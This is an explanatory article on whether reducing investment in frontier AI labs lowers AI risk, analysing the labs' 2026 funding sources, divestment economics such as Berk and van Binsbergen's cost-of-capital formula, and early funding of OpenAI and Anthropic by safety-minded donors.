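# Whether Reducing Investment in Frontier AI Labs Is an Effective Way to Reduce AI Risk

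## What is proposed, and where frontier labs get their money

Reducing investment in frontier AI labs is a proposed way of lowering the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. People who favour the strategy want investors and lenders to give these companies less money, or to charge more for it. The labs would then buy fewer chips and build new models more slowly, giving everyone else more time to prepare. The dangers range from people using AI to carry out attacks to humans losing control of AI systems. The labs acknowledge these dangers. Anthropic warned buyers of its shares about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted by NDTV Profit.

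Campaigners have used the same tactic against tobacco firms, apartheid South Africa and oil producers. Whether it is an effective way to reduce AI risk depends on what else the money and effort could do. The main alternative is direct safety work, which includes technical research on making AI systems safe and governance work on laws, standards and agreements. Much of the argument has taken place among people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. Some of these people have invested in the labs.

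### Four ways to withhold money

Investors buy shares in two kinds of market, and much of the strategy depends on the difference. In the primary market, the company sells to investors and keeps the money. This includes private funding rounds, new shares at a stock-market listing, and new loans and bonds. In the secondary market, one investor sells to another and the company receives nothing. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 included both kinds of sale. Anthropic issued about 956 million of the 980 million shares on sale at $83, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), so about $79 billion went to the company before fees and $2 billion to existing holders. By the end of the first day buyers were paying $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), but Anthropic received none of the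 extra $14 a share.

Selling existing shares, or divestment, happens in the secondary market. A university endowment that sells its stock in Alphabet, the owner of Google DeepMind, passes it to somebody else, and Alphabet has exactly as much cash as before. Any effect has to run through the cost of capital, which is the return that investors and lenders require before they will fund a company. Suppose investors expect a firm to earn $10 billion a year for good, and require 10 per cent. To them the firm is worth

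expected yearly profit ÷ required return = $10 billion ÷ 0.10 = $100 billion.

If so many holders sell that the remaining investors require a return of 10.5 per cent, the firm's value falls to about $95 billion. To raise $5 billion, the firm must then sell 5.25 per cent of itself instead of 5 per cent. A data centre with an expected return of 10.2 per cent is no longer worth building.

Refusing new money is more direct, because the investor withholds it from the company itself. For example, a venture fund declines to join a funding round, a bank declines to lend against a data centre, or a pension fund declines to buy shares when a lab goes public. If no one else provides the money, the lab does not get it.

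Few people who worry about AI own enough stock to affect its price, and fewer still are invited to invest in private funding rounds. They can instead campaign to influence investors and lenders, for example by asking pension funds to sell their shares or banks not to lend. The organisers hope to move far more of other people's money than they spend on the campaign.

Another approach is to lower the profits investors expect, without appealing to their consciences. Investors who expect strict laws, lawsuits, lost customers or a forced slowdown will pay less for the same shares. In the sum above, this shrinks the $10 billion and leaves the 10 per cent unchanged. Such expectations can shift in a day. On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, an index of chip companies fell 6 per cent, and SoftBank, a large investor in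 OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2 per cent (*Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*, The Straits Times, 2026). But a one-day fall in share prices takes no cash from a lab, and Anthropic completed the largest listing on record two months later.

Each of these approaches has to be judged by its counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happens and what would have happened anyway. A fund that withholds $100 million from a lab reduces the lab's funding by that amount only if nobody else replaces any of the money. A PitchBook analyst told The National that orders at Anthropic's listing came to about six times the number of shares available. Shares that one buyer declined would therefore mostly have gone to another.

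### Who pays for the labs

Customers now supply a large part of the money, and a boycott by investors would not reduce their payments. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Much of this is available for research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) found that in the first half of the year Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. That left nearly $11 billion from revenue of $16.3 billion. Computing for training, research and internal use took an estimated $5.9 billion or more, and salaries and other costs took most of the rest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026)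 gives an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included a one-off, non-cash charge of $2 billion.

For now, OpenAI depends on new capital much more than Anthropic does, so a refusal to invest would hurt it sooner. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The company was spending about two dollars for each one it earned. Growth may narrow the gap between spending and revenue. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters in October that OpenAI had reported annualised revenue of $50 billion to investors.

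That capital has come from private rounds as large as those once raised on stock markets. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In November it raised another $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, after first seeking as much as $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the spring at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. The announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund, lists investors including venture firms, large fund managers, and the state-backed funds MGX of Abu Dhabi and Temasek of Singapore. It also mentions $15 billion from big cloud companies.

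Those cloud companies and the chipmakers are unusual investors because they also sell the labs the computing that the money pays for. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon took part in a private sale of $26 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's listing. Such an investor gets part of its money back as sales, so it has a reason to fund a lab even when the shares look expensive. Anthropic considers the arrangement a risk to itself. Its draft prospectus, the document a company prepares for buyers before selling shares to the public, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors at the same time, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026).

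Suppliers also guarantee much of the debt. In October a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to put $63 billion into a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). About $43.5 billion of this is senior debt, which the borrower must repay first, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). If Anthropic fails to pay its rent and the chips sell for too little, Broadcom must make up much of the difference, to a maximum of about $43 billion. Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, in place of cash for some lease payments. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, rising to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue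 conditions. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports the terms of both the guarantee and the notes. Campaigners against lending to Anthropic therefore have to persuade banks not to make loans that Broadcom largely guarantees.

Alphabet and Meta train frontier models and earn money from other businesses, while Amazon and Microsoft build most of the data centres that the independent labs rent. Until recently, these four companies needed little outside capital. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $144.3 billion more than they spent on data centres and other fixed assets. In the same period of 2026, the surplus was $1.3 billion, on spending of $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). So they are raising money from investors. Together with the software company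 Oracle, they sold $218 billion of bonds in those nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet has planned sales of securities worth $85 billion, and Meta $95 billion with chipmakers' support, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Investors have more influence over these firms than they had a year ago, although the firms could still pay for most of their building from their own earnings.

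| Source of money | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales revenue | $10bn in the third quarter of 2026 | $17bn in the third quarter of 2026 | $498bn of cash from operations, January to September 2026 | Interfax-Ukraine; Boston 25 News; *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* |
| Venture and sovereign funds | Rounds of $122bn and $15bn in 2026, all investors together; about $65bn from SoftBank to date | $65bn round in spring 2026, including $15bn from cloud companies | None | Asianet Newsable; Music Business Worldwide; GIC |
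| Cloud and chip companies that are also suppliers | About $30bn from Nvidia to date | $26bn private sale of shares in November 2026 | Chipmakers' support for Meta's planned $95bn sale | Asianet Newsable; Israel National News; Finance.ua |
| Debt | — | $63bn and $35bn to buy chips for lease; up to $42bn of convertible notes | $218bn of bonds, January to September 2026, including Oracle's | Khaleej Times; UA.News; LaC News24 |
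| Public shareholders | None yet; a listing is possible in 2027 | $81.3bn listing, about $79bn of it for the company | Already listed | The Paypers; Israel National News |

### What the money has to cover

The four large companies plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The total was about $640 billion in January and, by a much-quoted count, about $725 billion in the spring; Amazon and Google have raised their plans since. Not all of this goes to frontier models, because the same data centres serve ordinary cloud customers. In November, Anthropic raised a total of $107.3 billion from the public and its suppliers, about 15 per cent of what these four companies plan to spend in 2026.

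Press reports have put Anthropic's own commitments to buy and lease computing at $417 billion, $518 billion and nearly $900 billion. Reuters took the $518 billion figure from a confidential draft of the prospectus in September, in a report carried by CNA, and called about 80 per cent of it binding. That share matches the $413.7 billion that Anthropic must mostly pay whether or not it uses the capacity, which consists of $161.2 billion in Broadcom leases and contracts of $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31.4 billion with Microsoft. The rest is up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, largely cancelable at 90 days' notice, and about $20 billion for AMD.

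The $417 billion figure comes from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which reports Fortune's reading of the prospectus. The figure covers agreements that begin in 2026 and 2027 and run for one to 20 years, and excludes a further $125–150 billion of reserved capacity. The article dates it to the end of 2025, which is hard to believe because Hindustan Times puts Anthropic's purchase commitments then at $55 billion, and the big Google and Amazon contracts started only in the spring of 2026.

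Both numbers are now out of date. Anthropic redacted the total in the prospectus it published on 26 October, and MarketWatch estimated it at up to $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). An amended version about a week later gave $895.4 billion. A later count is $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030, plus another $150–175 billion in deals with no fixed price, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). New contracts account for some of the growth since September. Anthropic's maximum spending with Musk's company rose to $120.5 billion, and the list now includes up to $86 billion for two smaller cloud firms, Nscale and Lambda, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026).

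How much withholding investment would constrain Anthropic depends more on when these bills fall due than on their total. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, and the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing added to it. The blogger thezvi emphasizes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still had $131.7 billion at the end of June, after raising $141.1 billion in its lifetime. Refusing it money today would therefore hardly affect next year's computing, but it could need investors later. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity arrives, while its sales were running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter. Unless revenue keeps growing fast, Anthropic will have to raise more money from investors.

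### How to judge the strategy

A campaign lowers risk only if it gets through several steps, and a weak result at any of them weakens the whole. One can write the chain as

risk reduction per campaign dollar = W × (1 − s) × D × R − C.

W is the money withheld from labs for each dollar that the campaign spends. The replacement share, s, is the fraction of the withheld money that other investors supply instead. D is how much later a given level of AI capability arrives for each dollar of funding that labs lose. R is the reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe from each month of that delay. C is what the strategy costs beyond the campaign's own budget, such as investment returns that a donor gives up and would have spent on safety research. Before subtracting C, one has to convert it into the risk reduction those resources would have produced, so that the units match.

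In a hypothetical example, a campaign spends $1 million and persuades investors to withhold $100 million. Others replace 95 per cent of that money, so the labs lose $5 million. If each $1 billion lost delays progress by one day, the campaign delays it by about seven minutes. If others replaced 99 per cent, the delay would be less than a minute and a half. A small error in estimating the replacement share can therefore matter more than a large error in another estimate.

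W is simple to work out when a bank refuses a loan, but selling existing shares withholds nothing from a lab directly. For share sales, and for attempts to lower expected profits, W is the new funding that a lab later fails to raise, or chooses not to raise, because capital has become more expensive. R can be negative, because delay makes a catastrophe more likely if the labs that slow down are the careful ones and a reckless rival catches up. In that case, the more delay a campaign causes, the more harm it does.

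D also differs from lab to lab. A billion-dollar drop in funding would hurt OpenAI, which loses more than that every month, far sooner than it would hurt Alphabet. The sections below estimate each factor, starting with how much selling existing shares raises a company's cost of capital.

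## Selling existing shares: how much it raises a company's cost of capital

Selling shares in Alphabet can slow the company's AI work only if it lowers the share price and the lower price leads the company to raise less money or build less. Investors can also sell listed shares in Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, since November 2026, Anthropic, but OpenAI has no listed shares.

### How a lower share price reaches the company

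Suppose a wave of sales pushes a company's share price from $100 down to $98. The company now needs more shares whenever it raises money or pays in stock. To raise $1 billion from investors, or to buy a start-up for $1 billion in stock, it needs 10.2 million shares instead of 10 million. An engineer who earns $500,000 a year in stock receives 5,102 shares instead of 5,000.

A company whose share price has fallen can still raise the same money, buy the same start-up or hire the same engineer by issuing more shares. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because they are left with a smaller part of the company. The company's AI work slows only if managers decide that this cost is too high and so raise less money, drop the acquisition or hire fewer engineers.

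A lower share price also raises the return that a new data centre has to match. In principle this applies even when a company pays for the data centre from its own profits, since it could buy back its cheap shares instead. But nobody can predict the return on an AI data centre to within several percentage points, so a change of a few hundredths of a point in the required return will rarely decide whether a company builds one.

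### Why other buyers offset most of the fall

When an investor sells shares, someone else buys them, and the buyer usually has no objection to the company. If campaigners push Alphabet's share price down while its expected profits stay the same, investors who care only about return will buy the shares until they are no longer a bargain.

Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead made this argument in 2018 for Founders Pledge, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, and called these buyers socially neutral investors. In a 2019 talk, Halstead supported the argument with evidence from stock indexes. When a company joins the S&P 500, index funds have to buy its shares, although nothing about its business has changed. The extra demand raises the price, and the effect is still present after three months but has probably disappeared by about six. A sale by campaigners should lower the price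 for a similar period, so it would hurt a company only if the company issued shares during those months.

Economists disagree about whether the recovery is complete. Some expect neutral investors to cancel the whole effect, some expect them to cancel more than half of it, and others think a substantial part could last beyond six months.

Halstead also recognised that the price cannot always recover after investors sell, because an industry in which nobody invested would not exist. He thought the price might start to stay down once the money withdrawn is about as large as the industry itself. For an industry that makes up a fifth of the stock market, that is a fifth of investors' money. The threshold might be four-fifths if traders could move freely between markets, but they cannot. In 2019 he estimated that fossil fuel companies made up about 20 per cent of the stock market and that strictly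 ethical investors held about 20 per cent of all invested money, so he thought the threshold might be near. He had no estimate of how large the effect would then be.

### Berk and van Binsbergen's formula

In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Journal of Financial Economics, 2025), finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen, at Stanford and Wharton, calculate how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital. They find that the increase depends mainly on three quantities: the share of investors' money held by those who refuse to own the targeted firms, the share of the market those firms make up, and how closely their stock moves with the rest of the market.

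They start with the standard model of share prices, in which investors weigh the expected return of their whole portfolio against its risk. They solve it once with identical investors, and once with a group that refuses to hold the targeted shares. Everyone else must then hold more of those shares, and will do so only for a higher return. The difference between the two solutions is approximately

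rise in cost of capital = P × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²).

P is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, which Berk and van Binsbergen set at 6 per cent from the historical record. V is the targeted firms' fraction of the market's value. γ is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to those who refuse to hold the targeted shares, and ρ is the correlation between the returns of those shares and the returns of other shares.

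The term γ/(1 − γ) is the proportion by which the remaining investors must increase their holdings of the targeted shares. If 2 per cent of the money leaves, they must hold about 2 per cent more. If half leaves, they must hold twice as much.

The last term is the main reason the result is so small. An investor who takes on more of the targeted shares can sell some others that move almost identically and end up with nearly the same risk as before. In a podcast, Berk and van Binsbergen (2022) gave the example of someone who wants to own energy companies and can buy Shell if British Petroleum is unavailable. Investors require a higher return only for the risk that the two groups of shares do not have in common, which is about 13.5 per cent of the risk when the correlation is 0.93.

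For their main calculation, Berk and van Binsbergen used the indexes of the British firm FTSE. They counted a company as targeted if it was in FTSE's broad US index but missing from FTSE4Good, the version for investors with environmental and social concerns. These companies made up 27 per cent of the market by value. Funds with such concerns held 2 per cent of the money in mutual funds. The formula then gives

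6% × 0.27 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0044%,

or 0.44 basis points, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point. A $100 billion company whose investors require a return of 10 per cent would lose about $44 million of its value. If it sells 5 per cent of itself in new shares, it receives about $2 million less, out of $5 billion.

Berk and van Binsbergen argue that investors accounting for more than 80 per cent of the market would have to sell before companies noticed, and in the podcast they said 85 per cent. This threshold is consistent with raising the cost of capital by a full percentage point, say from 8 to 9 per cent, which takes 82 per cent of investors according to the formula. Raising it by one per cent of its own level, from 8 to 8.08 per cent, would take only 27 per cent.

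That is a demanding standard, since a smaller rise could stop some projects. But a rise of half a percentage point would still require 70 per cent of investors to divest, and a quarter of a point would require 53 per cent. The formula also has no tipping point of the kind Halstead looked for. The cost of capital rises by about 5 basis points when a fifth of investors divest and by about 22 when half do, and it climbs steeply only when few buyers remain.

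Even then, there is a limit to how far selling can lower the share price. If the price fell to almost nothing, anyone willing to own the shares could get the company's profits almost for free. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that the chief executive of an oil company could buy the whole stream of profits for very little. Some of the investors who had sold would also buy back in to earn such high returns.

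### The test on companies entering and leaving an index

Berk and van Binsbergen then looked for the effect in actual share prices. FTSE adds companies to its FTSE4Good US index and removes them as their environmental and social records change, and funds that track the index have to buy or sell the shares to match. The largest of these funds is Vanguard's social index fund, which had about $12 billion in 2021. If divestment affects share prices, a company's shares should rise when it joins the index and fall when it leaves.

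Berk and van Binsbergen matched the indexes' holdings from 2002 to 2021 with the quarterly returns of US shares. They separated the effect of joining FTSE4Good from the effect of joining FTSE's ordinary US index, because joining the ordinary index would bring in buyers for reasons unrelated to ethics. They estimated that entering FTSE4Good raised a company's share price by 0.24 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

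Dividing the percentage change in a share's price by its duration gives the change in the cost of capital. Duration is the percentage by which the price falls when the required return rises by one percentage point. For a company with steady profits and a required return of 10 per cent, duration is about 10, so the estimated change in the cost of capital is 2.4 basis points. A comparison of the average returns of companies inside and outside FTSE4Good also showed a difference close to zero, and its sign changed from one version of the test to another.

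The result agrees with the formula, but it is weak evidence about a large campaign because so little money was moving. The US stock market was worth about $50 trillion in 2021, and Vanguard's fund would have bought roughly 0.03 per cent of a company that entered the index. All the ethical index funds together held a little over $200 billion, so if they had all bought at once, they would have taken about half of one per cent. If each dollar of purchases raised a company's value by a dollar, the price would have risen by about 3 basis points with Vanguard's fund alone and 55 with all the funds. The measured rise was 24 basis points, which is consistent with both a market that absorbs sales easily and one in which prices move dollar for dollar.

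### The formula for AI shares

By one investor's rough count, frontier labs and the hardware and infrastructure companies around them make up nearly 30 per cent of an S&P 500 index fund, slightly more than the 27 per cent used for V in the original calculation. Raising V to 30 per cent, with the other inputs unchanged, raises the estimated effect on the cost of capital from 0.44 to 0.5 basis points.

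Two other differences matter more. First, someone who avoids only Alphabet can buy Microsoft instead, but selling every AI company leaves the remaining investors with more of a sector that depends on a single technology. Other shares are a poorer substitute for that sector, so ρ is probably lower than 0.93. Second, AI shares are likely to be more volatile than the market. The full formula multiplies the effect by the square of the ratio of the targeted shares' volatility to the market's. Berk and van Binsbergen could leave this factor out because the ratio was about one for their companies. If AI shares are one and a half times as volatile as the market, the effect more than doubles.

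| Case | Share of market targeted | Wealth that refuses to hold it | Correlation with other shares | Volatility relative to market | Rise in cost of capital (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen, main calculation | 27% | 2% | 0.93 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Same authors, targets defined by ethical funds' holdings | 18% | 2% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Same authors, highest count of ethical investors | 27% | 33% | 0.93 | 1 | 10.6 |
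| AI shares, other inputs unchanged | 30% | 2% | 0.93 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AI shares, harder to replace | 40% | 2% | 0.80 | 1.5 | 4 |
| AI shares, harder to replace, large campaign | 40% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.5 | 22 |
| AI shares, harder to replace, small campaign | 40% | 0.1% | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The inputs for AI shares are illustrative, and they raise the result by as much as nine times if investors with the same 2 per cent of wealth take part. A rise of 4 basis points in the cost of capital would cost the $100 billion company about $20 million on its $5 billion sale of new shares.

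But the size of the target also makes it harder to recruit investors. A pension fund can drop tobacco and still own almost the whole market, whereas dropping AI means giving up a third of the market or more, including the companies behind much of its recent growth. In the last row of the table, 0.1 per cent of investors take part. They hold $50 billion of a $50 trillion market, and the cost of capital rises by a fifth of a basis point.

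### Evidence that sales move prices more than this

Berk and van Binsbergen assume that every remaining investor is ready to buy when a share becomes slightly cheap, but much of the money in the stock market is not managed that way. In *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen point out that households hand their savings to institutions with rules to follow, such as keeping a fixed proportion in shares. Such a fund cannot put much more into shares just because they have fallen. Gabaix and Koijen estimate that each dollar moved into the stock market raises its total value by about $5, which is about a hundred times the effect most standard models would give. They call this the inelastic markets hypothesis.

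The $5 figure applies to money that enters or leaves the stock market as a whole. A university that sells Alphabet shares and buys shares in a drug company doesn't change the total amount invested in the market. For a single company's shares, *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021) derives a smaller figure from how buy and sell orders move prices. It estimates that a dollar of purchases raises the company's value by roughly a dollar.

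This would change the result a great deal. Suppose investors with 2 per cent of an AI company's shares sell them all, and the price falls by 2 per cent and stays there. With steady profits, the required return rises by 20 basis points, from 10 to 10.2 per cent, which is about 45 times the increase in Berk and van Binsbergen's main calculation. The $100 billion company would receive $100 million less for its new shares, instead of $2 million less.

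Fixed rules explain part of the gap. If only a quarter of investors' money were free to respond, each of those investors would have to take on about four times as many extra shares, and the formula would give roughly 1.8 basis points instead of 0.44. The rest depends largely on time. Halstead's evidence from indexes suggests that a price can fall by 2 per cent on the day of a large sale and recover over the following months as slower buyers arrive. A company that issues shares in the same week suffers the whole fall, but it may avoid the fall entirely by waiting half a year.

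*Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2025) uses hand-collected data on what companies believe their cost of capital to be. Since 2016, green companies have put theirs one percentage point lower than other companies have. Some energy firms have also used a lower rate for their green divisions than for the rest of the business. The one-point gap is more than 200 times the figure from Berk and van Binsbergen's formula and could change what gets built.

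Not all of this gap is due to people selling shares. It opened as governments also became more concerned about the climate, and companies that expect carbon taxes and subsidies have good reason to see green projects as safer. *Climate impact investing* (2025) fits a separate model to US data, in which green investors have a real but limited effect at their present share of wealth and a stronger one when they expect tighter regulation. AI companies have faced no comparable change in policy.

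### Whether rich companies need to care

People worried about AI have often treated the largest technology companies as a special case. Zvi Mowshowitz advised against investing in any AI company that could be short of funds, because the money would speed it up. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, but not for Facebook, in a passage that a commenter quotes under the forum post *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*. Others argued that Microsoft and Google already had more cash than they could use, so buying their shares would not lead to one more data centre. By the same reasoning, selling the shares would not prevent one from being built. Berk and van Binsbergen make a similar argument about Apple, which they say has so much cash from its profits that it does not need to raise capital, so a lower share price would not change its investment.

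A critic replied in 2026 that the big companies, even those with huge reserves, were now raising outside money to build data centres, so a higher share price could lead to more borrowing and more building. The figures support the reply. By 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were spending almost all the cash they earned from their operations on data centres and other fixed assets, and they were selling bonds on a large scale.

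These companies now have a use for investors' money, but that does not mean their share prices control their spending. Most of what they have raised is debt, and a lender mainly cares whether a company's earnings will cover the interest. A fall of one or two per cent in the share price hardly affects that. The share price matters more directly when a company sells new shares, as Anthropic did in November.

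### A range for the replacement share

To estimate the replacement share for existing shares, one can count each dollar sold as a dollar withheld, and then ask how much of it the company ends up without. The answer is roughly

loss to the company per dollar sold = m × f.

The replacement share is 1 − m × f, where m is the fall in the company's value for each dollar of shares sold, and f is the value of the new shares the company issues before the price recovers, as a fraction of its total value. New shares can include those it uses for acquisitions or staff pay.

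Let m be the percentage fall in the price of the targeted shares for each 1 per cent of them that investors sell. On Berk and van Binsbergen's main figures, m is about 0.02, since investors sell 2 per cent of the shares and the price falls by about 0.04 per cent. On Bouchaud's estimate, m is about 1. It could be higher still if the sellers leave the stock market altogether. Gabaix and Koijen estimate that each $1 withdrawn from the stock market lowers its total value by about $5. That loss would be spread across all companies, so AI companies that make up 30 per cent of the market would lose about $1.50.

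The value of f varies by company. Alphabet's planned sale of securities is perhaps 2 per cent of its value, even if they are all shares. Anthropic's private round in spring 2026 was about 7 per cent of its value, and OpenAI's in March was about 14 per cent.

A low estimate uses m = 0.02 and f = 0.02. The company then loses 0.04 cents for each dollar of shares sold, and the replacement share is 99.96 per cent. A high estimate, for a lab that raises a great deal of money while its share price is still down, uses m = 1.5 and f = 0.1. The lab then loses 15 cents per dollar, and the replacement share is 85 per cent. For a large listed company whose share price partly recovers, m = 0.5 and f = 0.02 are reasonable middle values, which give a replacement share of 99 per cent.

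These figures leave out any cuts that managers make to spending from company profits, which would lower the replacement share, and any harm to a company's reputation. They also assume that managers don't make up the difference by issuing more shares, which would raise the replacement share. If a campaign persuades investors to sell $100 million of shares in AI companies, the companies end up with about $1 million less to spend under the middle estimate, $40,000 less under the low one and $15 million less under the high one.

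## Refusing new money in funding rounds, listings and loans

Refusing to give a lab new money can reduce its funding directly, without the share price having to fall or the lab's managers having to react to the fall. If investors refuse a lab $100 million, it raises $100 million less, unless other investors supply some of it.

### When other funders cannot easily step in

How much of the refused money other investors supply depends partly on how many of them there are. If three investors were going to fund a company equally and one refuses, the other two must each put in 50 per cent more to make up the difference, whereas with a hundred investors the other ninety-nine would each need to put in only about 1 per cent more.

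A funding shortfall also affects a young lab more than an established company. A young lab has no revenue and needs results from this year's money to attract next year's, so a shortfall can reduce every later round. An established company can wait a few months or spend its revenue.

Some funders also know things that others don't. If a bank stops lending to a company after ten years, a new bank has to learn the company's accounts from scratch and will wonder why the old one left. AI labs were probably in a similar position before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, because few investors could judge a company that had no product and hoped to build machines as capable as people. Some of those who took the idea seriously also worried about its dangers.

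Only a few banks can arrange very large loans. If most of them refuse a borrower together, smaller lenders may not be able to lend enough.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

People worried about AI risk helped fund OpenAI in 2017 and Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, when both labs were young. If refusing money ever had a good chance of slowing a frontier lab, it was then.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. The foundation wrote in *OpenAI General Support* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit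 OpenAI about once a week and to encourage research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

OpenAI first approached the foundation about money for safety research only, and the foundation proposed the larger grant, which suggests that OpenAI was not short of cash. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) put the grant at 3 per cent of OpenAI's eventual endowment and concluded that OpenAI was getting something other than money, namely the endorsement of a leading funder of AI safety.

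The 3 per cent figure is a share of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founding donors promised, most of which never arrived. OpenAI said in 2024 that its non-profit had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore about a fifth of the donations OpenAI received, and a fifth would have been much harder to replace than 3 per cent.

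Moskovitz later defended the grant on the Effective Altruism Forum. He put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have moved its 2019 fundraising earlier or received more from its other donors. A commenter replied that few critics imagined a world without OpenAI, and that they instead imagined an OpenAI with less money or one that had to accept worse terms.

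Another commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model that impresses investors. The value of a $30 million grant then depends on how much other money the lab has:

extra chance of success = 0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.99³⁰),

where n is the number of draws that the lab can already afford. With no other money, the grant adds 26 percentage points to the chance of success. With $970 million from others, it adds less than 0.002 points, because the lab would almost certainly have succeeded anyway. With about $105 million, which is close to what OpenAI's other donors gave, it adds nine points.

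Moskovitz thought the analogy was wrong. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI lab with little revenue, and had seen it raise money repeatedly on a good story and small milestones. He argued that to replace the grant, OpenAI needed only a result good enough to raise another $30 million, rather than the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019. His reply is fair, because investors rarely wait for a single spectacular success. But without the grant, OpenAI would still have had to spend time on fundraising earlier, with less to show investors.

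Moskovitz's account is also a problem for people who favour refusal. He expected OpenAI would have set up its for-profit company sooner if it had run short of donations. The replacement money would then have come from investors who wanted a return, and a foundation concerned with safety would have had no seat on the board.

### Anthropic's first investors

After leaving OpenAI, Anthropic's founders raised $124 million in May 2021 in their first large funding round, a Series A. The investors included Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. About a year later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive Sam Bankman-Fried was then a prominent donor in effective altruism, bought $500 million of shares in a $580 million round. The shares carried no votes, so they gave FTX no say in how Anthropic used the money.

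In 2025 Tallinn discussed these investments with a critic on the forum LessWrong. He said that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that if he had declined, Anthropic would most likely have turned to venture capital from the start, as several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did. He thought it would have raised as much, perhaps at a higher valuation. He said the founders chose investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. He also planned to give the proceeds to safety work.

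The critic was more interested in a collective refusal than in Tallinn refusing alone. If the whole community of people worried about AI had declined to support another lab, Anthropic might have lost much of its early support, including people who would have worked there. Tallinn agreed that naming safety-minded investors might have helped Anthropic recruit, although he wasn't sure. The critic accepted that a collective refusal would have alienated the founders and lost the community its influence over them, as well as any gains on the shares, but still thought it would have been better to coordinate and keep another such company from getting started.

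The critic also suggested that investors with doubts about a lab should publish them before investing, so that engineers considering a job there could take them into account. Investors may find it harder to criticise a company in public once they have put money into it.

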